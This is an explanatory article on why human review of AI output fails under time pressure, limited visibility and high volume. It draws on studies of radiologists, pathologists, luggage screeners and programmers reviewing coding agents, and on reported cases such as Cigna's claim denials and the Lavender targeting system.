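# How time pressure, limited visibility, unclear authority and high volume weaken human review of AI work

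## What human review is for and how to tell whether it works

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system produces or does. Much of this oversight is review, in which a person, the reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects the system's work before it takes effect. Doctors review messages to patients drafted by a language model, caseworkers review recommendations on benefits, and programmers review AI-written code. Regulators also rely on review, and the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

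When reviewers miss errors, their working conditions often matter as much as their diligence. Four conditions recur across professions: too little time, too little information about how the output was produced, uncertainty about who may reject or stop it, and too much to review.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) split oversight into monitoring and intervening, and judge both by whether they make harm from the system less likely or less severe. By that standard, review is ineffective if the reviewer reads every output but never stops a bad one.

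### Three reviewers at work

A patient writes to a clinic about a new prescription. A language model drafts the reply, and a doctor checks the draft against the patient's record, edits it and sends it. The draft may contain a wrong statement or omit a warning the patient needed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that when Biro and colleagues planted errors in such drafts in 2025, the reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of them. The physicians missed omissions about as often as wrong statements.

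For a programmer, review starts with a pull request, a proposed change to a software project that others review before it is merged. The programmer reads the changed lines, looks at the test results and checks whether the change does what the team wanted and nothing else. More and more pull requests come from agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at the company Nuro that work through the night and have finished pull requests ready by morning.

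The third reviewer is the user of such an agent. Before the agent runs a command on the user's computer, the software displays the command and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. The user is reviewing a single step of unfinished work and has to guess what it will lead to. Some steps, such as deleting files that have no backup, can't be undone. By contrast, the programmer can reverse a bad change later, and the doctor can see the whole message on the screen.

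### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) concluded that a person must meet four conditions for their oversight to reduce risk. The group included lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists.

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that colleagues ignore as a matter of routine. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".
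- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep removes this ability, but so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders off.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must both guard against unfair rankings and invite only the best-looking candidates has a conflict here.

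The conditions for power, access and self-control together make up a standard philosophical account of moral responsibility. An effective overseer, in this scheme, is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. One consequence deserves notice. If a reviewer had no way to see the error, or no way to stop it, then on this account the reviewer was not morally responsible for letting it through, even if their name is on the approval. (Legal responsibility is another matter, and Sterz and colleagues warn against equating the two.)

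The four working conditions differ in which of these requirements they undermine. Time pressure mostly reduces epistemic access, since a person with a few seconds cannot learn enough to judge. In extreme cases it also removes causal power, because nobody can use an override that is available for only a split second. Limited visibility is by definition a loss of epistemic access.

Unclear authority mainly reduces a reviewer's causal power, but it also affects their intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of staff who must file a report whenever they overrule the system. Someone who doubts that they could justify the decision may leave a bad output alone. Gaube and colleagues add that reviewers need intervention to be feasible as well as permitted, which depends on the effort, the delay and the potential harm to the reviewer's reputation.

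Sterz and colleagues include exhaustion, which damages attention and self-control, in their list of hindrances, but not volume. A long queue also leaves less time for each item. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), the public-policy scholar Ben Green points out that high volume and time pressure usually occur together, with overseers working through many cases on a tight schedule.

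The scheme is deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things, which seems reasonable. As a result, the four conditions work as a checklist for designing a review job, but they can't show whether the reviewer catches errors. That requires counting the errors the reviewer catches and misses.

### Three rates, and why the easiest one misleads

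The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer accepts. Organisations can read the approval rate directly from their logs, but it is a poor guide to whether review works.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. Reviewer A rejects 30 commands, including all 10 dangerous ones. Reviewer B also rejects 30, but all of them are harmless, so the 10 dangerous commands run.

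| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands rejected (of 10) | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless commands rejected (of 990) | 20 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The arithmetic behind this is short. If *p* is the share of outputs that are flawed, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − *pC* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

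When *p* is 1%, a flawless reviewer would approve 99% of these commands, and a person who clicked "allow" without reading would approve 100%. Catching every bad command instead of none therefore lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, and any other rejections are false alarms. So when Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, that rate is compatible with both excellent review and no review.

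Catch rate and false alarm rate belong together, because anyone can reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose handling the pair with signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. It separates sensitivity, meaning how well a person can tell flawed from sound, from response bias, meaning how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

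*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who rejects at random has equal rates and a *d′* of zero.

A reviewer who catches half of the dangerous commands and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones has a *d′* of about 2.05. Telling this reviewer to be more careful may only lower their threshold for objecting, without changing their sensitivity. In that case, a catch rate of 84% comes with a false alarm rate of roughly 14%, or more than 140 needless refusals in the example above. Few workplaces would tolerate that for long. Better information or more time can raise sensitivity, so that both rates can improve at once.

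Nobody can compute a catch rate without knowing which outputs were flawed, and an approval log does not contain that information. Researchers get around this by planting errors, as Biro and colleagues did. An organisation can do the same, or have experts re-examine a sample of approved work. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, also suggest comparing the system's performance with and without oversight, which would reveal a reviewer who does more harm than good. All of these measures need some weighting by severity, because a reviewer who corrects nine spelling mistakes and misses one overdose has a catch rate of 90%.

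### Automation bias and anchoring

People who work with an automated aid tend to follow its suggestions without enough checking, even when the suggestions are wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. Mosier and colleagues coined the term and, as *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts, distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person gives up a correct judgement because the machine suggests something else. For example, a doctor remembers the right dose but sees a different one in the machine's draft and assumes the draft is right. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a programmer might miss a bug after skimming a file because the automated checker raised no warning.

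Reviewers can become less attentive for reasons other than laziness. In the example above, 990 of 1,000 checks turn up nothing. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Small amounts of extra effort matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

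Anchoring is a related effect with a different cause. When people see a suggestion first, it pulls their later judgement towards it. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a judge who sees a high computer-generated risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to conclude that the risk is high, partly because the score draws attention to whatever in the file agrees with it. This can happen even to someone with no special faith in machines, as long as the suggestion comes first. In ordinary review it nearly always does, because the reviewer starts from the AI's finished answer.

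Some of what is called automation bias may simply be how people take advice when they are uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

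The clearest numbers on errors of commission come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is a standard scale for breast imaging. Its categories are not diagnoses, but doctors use them to decide what happens next. The radiologists saw a category beside each image, supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America.

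| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The first column shows that all three groups departed from a *correct* suggestion in about a fifth of cases, so they weren't simply accepting whatever was on the screen. The inexperienced readers disagreed with the suggestion fairly often but still corrected few of the wrong ones.

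The researchers simulated the AI in this experiment but told the radiologists it was real, so the results show how people respond to advice they believe came from a machine. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how well the same radiologists read alone, and correct suggestions may explain part of the gap between the columns. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but weak evidence of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

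Experience sometimes gives more than partial protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without the AI. Neither study had enough readers in each group to establish how much experience helps.

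Errors of omission leave nothing on the screen for a reviewer to disagree with. Sánchez also reviews an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity, or the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they read with the AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the readers' eyes rested on these images less often and for shorter periods. This too was a small study, and the researchers had deliberately filled its set of cases with errors.

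AI assistance can still improve doctors' results overall. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. But a tool can improve average results while its users still struggle to notice the cases it gets wrong, which are the ones review is meant to catch.

### Why review is required, and how it can do harm

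People have sensible reasons for wanting a human in the process. AI systems fail in situations their developers did not foresee, and their performance can decline as the world changes. Sterz and colleagues also list the hopes that people will weigh ethical and social norms better than a machine and treat unusual cases more fairly. A human decision-maker also gives the person affected by a decision someone to question and hold accountable.

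An organization that buys an AI system because it is more accurate than its staff may have trouble relying on those staff to correct it. "Human oversight of AI", an article in the psychology magazine *In-Mind*, imagines a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. A doctor who overruled the tool at every disagreement would bring accuracy back down to 80%. To improve on the tool's results, the doctor must know when to overrule it, and the doctor's lower accuracy is a reason to doubt that they can. This argument is strongest when the doctor and the tool judge from the same evidence. A doctor who knows that the patient stopped taking a drug last week can catch an error that the more accurate tool could not have avoided.

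The same article compares two imaginary hospitals, one where the tool writes treatment plans on its own and one where doctors review them. Most people would probably prefer the second, since research finds that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. That comfort depends on the human's presence, but the treatment plans improve only if the human catches errors. A reviewer who catches nothing leaves the error rate unchanged while making people more confident in the result.

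That extra confidence can lead organisations to skip other safeguards. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 messages for a hospital, 10 of them with serious errors, and managers see no need for a second safeguard because they expect doctors to catch nine of the 10. If the doctors catch only between a quarter and a third, as in the planted-error study, about seven bad messages reach patients. If the managers hadn't been counting on the review, they might have paid for an automatic check of doses or decided not to use the tool. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, warns that both the organisations using these systems and the people subject to their decisions can have such unfounded expectations.

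Ben Green argues against relying on human review in government. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, but the evidence suggests that they cannot do so reliably. Second, the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their basic problems. This gives agencies a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, blame can fall on the frontline worker who approved the decision instead of the vendor that built the system and the agency that bought it. Gaube and colleagues call this an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

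Green's first claim is more open to dispute than his second. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which human operators did identify the errors of automated systems, and they read the research as mixed. Green's second claim, that agencies adopt human review without checking whether it works, holds even if review sometimes succeeds. He therefore argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public should be able to examine both before the agency goes ahead.

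## Time pressure

Time pressure means having less time for an item than a proper check would take. It may come from a countdown on a screen, a daily quota or a full waiting room. People make more mistakes when they hurry, with or without AI. But a reviewer of AI work also has a ready answer, and may give it more weight than it deserves when rushed.

### Stopping too early

Psychologists call the basic effect the speed-accuracy trade-off. In a common explanation, a person looks at one detail after another, each adding a little to the case for one verdict or the other, and decides when one side is far enough ahead. A deadline makes them decide on a smaller lead.

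A worked example with invented numbers shows what this does to the influence of a suggestion. Suppose each detail a reviewer checks points to the right verdict with a probability of 60% and to the wrong one with a probability of 40%. With plenty of time, the reviewer stops when one side leads by ten details. In a hurry, they stop at a lead of four. A suggestion from the AI gives its side a head start of three. If *N* is the lead at which the reviewer stops, *s* is the head start of the right verdict (negative when the suggestion is wrong) and *r* = 0.4/0.6, then

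probability of the right verdict = (1 − *r*^(*N* + *s*)) / (1 − *r*^(2*N*)).

| | Unhurried (lead of 10) | Hurried (lead of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 98% | 84% |
| Correct suggestion | 99.5% | 98% |
| Wrong suggestion | 94% | 35% |

The AI's suggestion contributes three points in both columns, out of the ten that an unhurried reviewer needs and the four that a hurried reviewer needs. Haste therefore does little damage when the AI is right but a lot when it is wrong.

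People may simply respond when the machine does instead of treating its suggestion as a head start. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) used a computational model to separate these two uses in an air traffic control task. Participants with the aid were more accurate than people working without it when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found a way to observe people stopping early. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Each image was greyed out except for a small window that the participant moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the bag each person had looked at. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. The first group got 90.4% of bags right and the second 83.7%. Sensitivity fell from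 2.81 to 1.96 on a measure similar to *d′*, and most of the extra mistakes were missed weapons. (A participant who ran out of time counted as having answered "no weapon", which may explain some of them.)

The hurried group cut their search short mainly when the bag held no weapon. This is because people can stop searching as soon as they find a weapon, but have to look everywhere to be sure there isn't one. Similarly, a reviewer can reject a document after finding one serious fault, but has to check all of it before approving it. Deadlines should therefore weaken reviews most when they end in approval.

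Hurried participants also relied on their expectations. Most weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With five seconds, people were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the weapon was somewhere else, but with ten seconds there was no such gap. A hurried reviewer who knows where an AI system usually goes wrong may likewise catch the familiar errors and miss the others.

### Why rejecting takes longer than approving

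A doctor can approve a drafted message with one click. To reject it, the doctor has to find the fault, confirm it, and then write a better sentence or start again. If the schedule allows two minutes per message and a rewrite takes five, one rejection uses the time for two and a half messages, so even a conscientious doctor has a reason to let a doubtful sentence pass.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in effort without imposing a deadline in *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make. Half of the participants only had to flag a wrong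 figure, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

Those who had to type the right figure accepted more wrong figures but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work therefore seems to have changed their response bias. One plausible benefit is that someone who looks for the right figure may find that the AI's figure was correct.

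Whether the trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does. A false alarm about an emissions figure wastes a few minutes, while a wrong dose that a doctor lets through may injure someone. Where the loss of corrections matters, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another repair those the first group flags.

The researchers also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. How hard an error was to spot mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules.

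Spending more time did not reliably solve this problem. Participants did not slow down for wrong suggestions, spending about as long on them (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). In a regression that controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also raised more false alarms. Participants chose their own pace, so these figures cannot show what would happen if an employer gave everyone more time.

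### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied professionals doing a task from their own work. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each participant looked at 20 tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells.

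This estimate matters because some genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%. If a pathologist wrongly estimates that a sample is above it, the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

The participants first made all 20 estimates alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with an estimate from a working AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants judged ten images with no time limit and ten with a ten-second countdown.

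To measure how far advice moves a person, researchers use the weight of advice. If *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the true figure is 20%, the pathologist's revised estimate has also crossed the 25% threshold, changing a correct classification to a wrong one.

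The formula can give values below 0 or above 1, and it breaks down when the advice equals the first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a variant for their main comparison:

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

It always lies between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 in the same example, but it no longer shows whether a person moved towards the advice or away from it.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
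|---|---|---|
| Average error when working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements changed to wrong ones after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. It also seems to have reduced the effect of time pressure, since the time limit added 1.7 points of error when participants worked alone and only 0.5 points when they had the AI's help. This second finding is tentative because the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

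Participants relied more on the AI when they were short of time, and the difference was significant. In a separate regression, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the time limit, while the weight on the participant's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Automation bias, by contrast, was no more frequent under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues counted it when a participant was on the right side of the 25% threshold when working alone but on the wrong side, with the AI, after seeing its advice. This happened in about 7% of assessments, both with and without the time limit. Those assessments include images on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate must have been higher among images on which it was wrong.

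When it did happen under the countdown, the estimates were further from the truth. The two averages rest on only 19 cases each, with widely scattered errors, so the gap may be due to chance, but it fits the rest of the results. A person who moves further towards a bad number ends up further from the right one, even if they cross the threshold no more often.

Across both conditions, wrong advice turned 38 correct classifications into wrong ones, while correct advice fixed only 29. So although the AI reduced the average error, it did slightly more harm than good among the changes that crossed the threshold, which a laboratory would care about when deciding whether to run a genetic test.

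Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was better than their own and 0.30 when it was worse, so they weren't following it blindly. More experienced participants relied on it less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, which suggests that a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked.

Some of the apparent changes of mind may be ordinary variation, because the "initial" estimate came two weeks before the AI's advice and people who judge the same image twice seldom give exactly the same answer. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists normally feel time pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a ten-second clock.

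### Does haste increase reliance on AI?

Earlier findings conflict. In *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), Rice, Hughes and colleagues found that people depended more on automation under time limits. In a follow-up, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended more on the aid, and their results improved when it was highly reliable but got worse when it was not.

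The hypothetical reviewer from the start of this section behaves the same way. In a hurry and without help, the reviewer is right 84% of the time. An aid that is right 95% of the time raises that to about 95%, and one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to about 73%.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such benefit from time pressure. Their participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each luggage image. When the aid's advice came first, time pressure harmed performance as much with the aid as without it. When the advice came after the person's own inspection, time pressure harmed only people working without the aid. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

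Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reliance can fall under time pressure. But its main findings are about performance, which can suffer when people ignore a good aid or trust a poor one. In the later luggage study with the moving window, Rieger and colleagues found no sign that hurried people depended more on the aid.

They offer two explanations for the conflict with Rice's results. First, Rice and colleagues used much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. Second, the aid in the luggage study was right only 85% of the time, while people working alone were right 88.3% of the time, so there was little to gain from following it. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024) reports a later experiment that fits this account. In a simulated medical search task, a reliable aid cancelled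 out the harm from time pressure, but people followed it without checking thoroughly.

The effect of time pressure also depends on whether people see the AI's recommendation before giving their own answer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation of it before they answered, while others gave their own answer first. In an experiment with 316 people, time pressure increased overreliance, meaning agreement with wrong recommendations, among those who saw the recommendation first. They also became quicker relative to the other groups. In most human review of AI work, reviewers also see the AI's output first.

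In an earlier experiment by the same group, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a timer. The results were mixed because the timer changed people's behaviour when they first worked under it, but they then kept behaving much the same way without it. If the same happens in real jobs, reviewers who learn their habits in a busy month may keep them when work slows down.

Explanations do not seem to remove the problem. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants first judged each review without help, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was wrong half the time. One group saw no explanation, one saw the words that had influenced the verdict, and one read an explanation written by ChatGPT. In some rounds, participants earned a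 bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The time limit lowered accuracy. Under the limit, participants in both groups with explanations made less use of correct advice and accepted wrong advice more often. People took about 20 seconds per review with the limit and about 30 without it. The evidence is stronger for the loss of accuracy than for the two changes in reliance, for which the regression found no significant effect of time pressure. ChatGPT's explanations were also doubtful evidence, because it could produce one for either verdict on the same review.

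Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* found a similar result in a task where people managed uncrewed vehicles with either 12 or 25 seconds per decision. Showing people more about how the aid worked helped them use it accurately but did not offset the effect of the shorter limit.

Much of the disagreement, then, comes from asking whether time pressure raises or lowers reliance on the AI. Haduong and Smith's participants became worse at choosing when to trust the AI when they hurried, rather than simply trusting it more.

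### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The luggage screeners had at least 4.5 seconds for each image. Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, apparently spent much less time on each claim, according to a March 2023 report by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The doctors used a system called PXDX, which compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When the two did not match, a company doctor signed off on the denial.

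According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Doctors could sign denials in batches, so the average does not mean that they looked at each claim for a second. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Nobody can open a patient's file at that speed, so the doctor's signature could not make the software's list more accurate.

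Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the claim that its doctors denied requests without examining them. It said PXDX was simple sorting technology, not AI, and sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The last point is true, but a patient can still be left with the bill. The time spent per claim also does not show how many denials were wrong. If the list was accurate, most denials may have been correct under the patients' policies.

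Patients in California filed a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to go ahead, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

State legislators have also regulated who makes these decisions. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and insurers may not let software deny care on those grounds. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by calling its system a sorting tool. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could assign a qualified doctor to every denial and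 still give that doctor too many to read.

### Twenty seconds per military target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which the army had used in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

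*The Guardian* published accounts from the same officers on the same day. One said he handled dozens of targets a day and added nothing as a human apart from a stamp of approval.

If these accounts are accurate, the check was quick because officers only confirmed that the target was male. This would catch the error if the system had marked a woman, but not if it had wrongly marked a man as a fighter. To catch that error, an officer would need to examine the intelligence behind the mark, and 20 seconds leaves little time to do so.

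The Israeli army disputed this description, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must conduct independent examinations to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law and army directives. The officers spoke anonymously, which makes their accounts hard for outsiders to check. The army described what analysts are required to do but gave no figure for how long they spent doing it.

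## Errors that do not show in finished work

Extra time helps only if the reviewer has a reason to use it, and finished AI work often gives none. A drafted message can read well, code can pass its tests, and a clinical note can have text under every heading, even when they contain errors. An error that causes no failed test, warning or other visible sign is called a silent defect, and a reviewer can miss it even with the whole output on the screen.

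Some silent defects are wrong statements and others are omissions, which a reviewer can miss even after confirming every line of a draft. If a draft message tells a patient to take a tablet four times a day, the doctor can doubt that sentence and compare it with the prescription. If the draft leaves out a warning about alcohol, there is no sentence to doubt. The doctor has to work out from the record or from memory what the message should contain, and then notice that the warning is missing.

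Software that checks AI work is much worse at detecting omissions than wrong statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight versions of an AI judge that reads the transcript of a consultation and scores the clinical note. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct note in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge. When a fact was missing, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. The proposed explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to point to. It is less clear whether people have the same weakness.

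### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times they had accepted AI work with little checking. Several judged an agent's work by whether the result ran. One would check a few functions and move on without reading the code. Another became careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Some had chosen to check less because the stakes were low, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

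Interviews can't show how often this happens, so the researchers watched 36 programmers at work. Each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. An automatic check ran before the programmer handed over the code. The correct code and the silently flawed code passed, but the visibly flawed code failed, and a comment explained the problem.

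The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They fixed 10 of 36 (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. One participant said that after an unexpected failure they suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped. The second-round rate comes from people who had just received feedback on their reviewing, which few workplaces provide so quickly.

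People who rated themselves as beginner programmers caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### A refund that the code ignored

In one task, an agent had to write a function that calculates each member's total by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. Its code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them too. Three tests with invented amounts show why this error was easy to miss.

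| Test | Correct total | Total from the flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

A programmer who ran only the first two tests would trust the code more. The second is a sensible test, since it covers one of the special cases in the task. Only the third test exposes the defect, though the programmer could also find it by reading the lines that handle refunds. The programmer would then still have to correct the code and test it again.

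This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and nine of the 12 people who faced it caught it. Only one of 12 caught the hardest, which was in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where the task needed "less than", so the code also merged back-to-back classes. To find this by testing, a programmer had to think to test two classes where one starts exactly when the other ends.

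Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got.

| Outcome of the review | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
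| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The largest group of failures came from general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for, or rerunning the supplied example, which could only confirm what the programmer already knew. After the test cases and the required check had passed, one participant "assumed the solution was correct".

In five cases, the programmer had evidence of the defect but did not recognize what it meant. To catch the defect, the programmer had to run a good test and know what the right answer would look like.

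In both rounds, people went beyond the required check in about nine cases out of ten. But they recognised 54% of the defects in the second round, compared with 31% in the first, apparently because they chose better tests and read the results more accurately.

These were short tasks with planted errors, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the stakes felt low. A programmer working on a real product might check more carefully. But a real pull request can be far longer than one function, and its author rarely writes down every requirement so clearly.

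### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Several interviewees had said that an obvious mistake jolted them back into checking. The experiment gives a first idea of how long this effect might last. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

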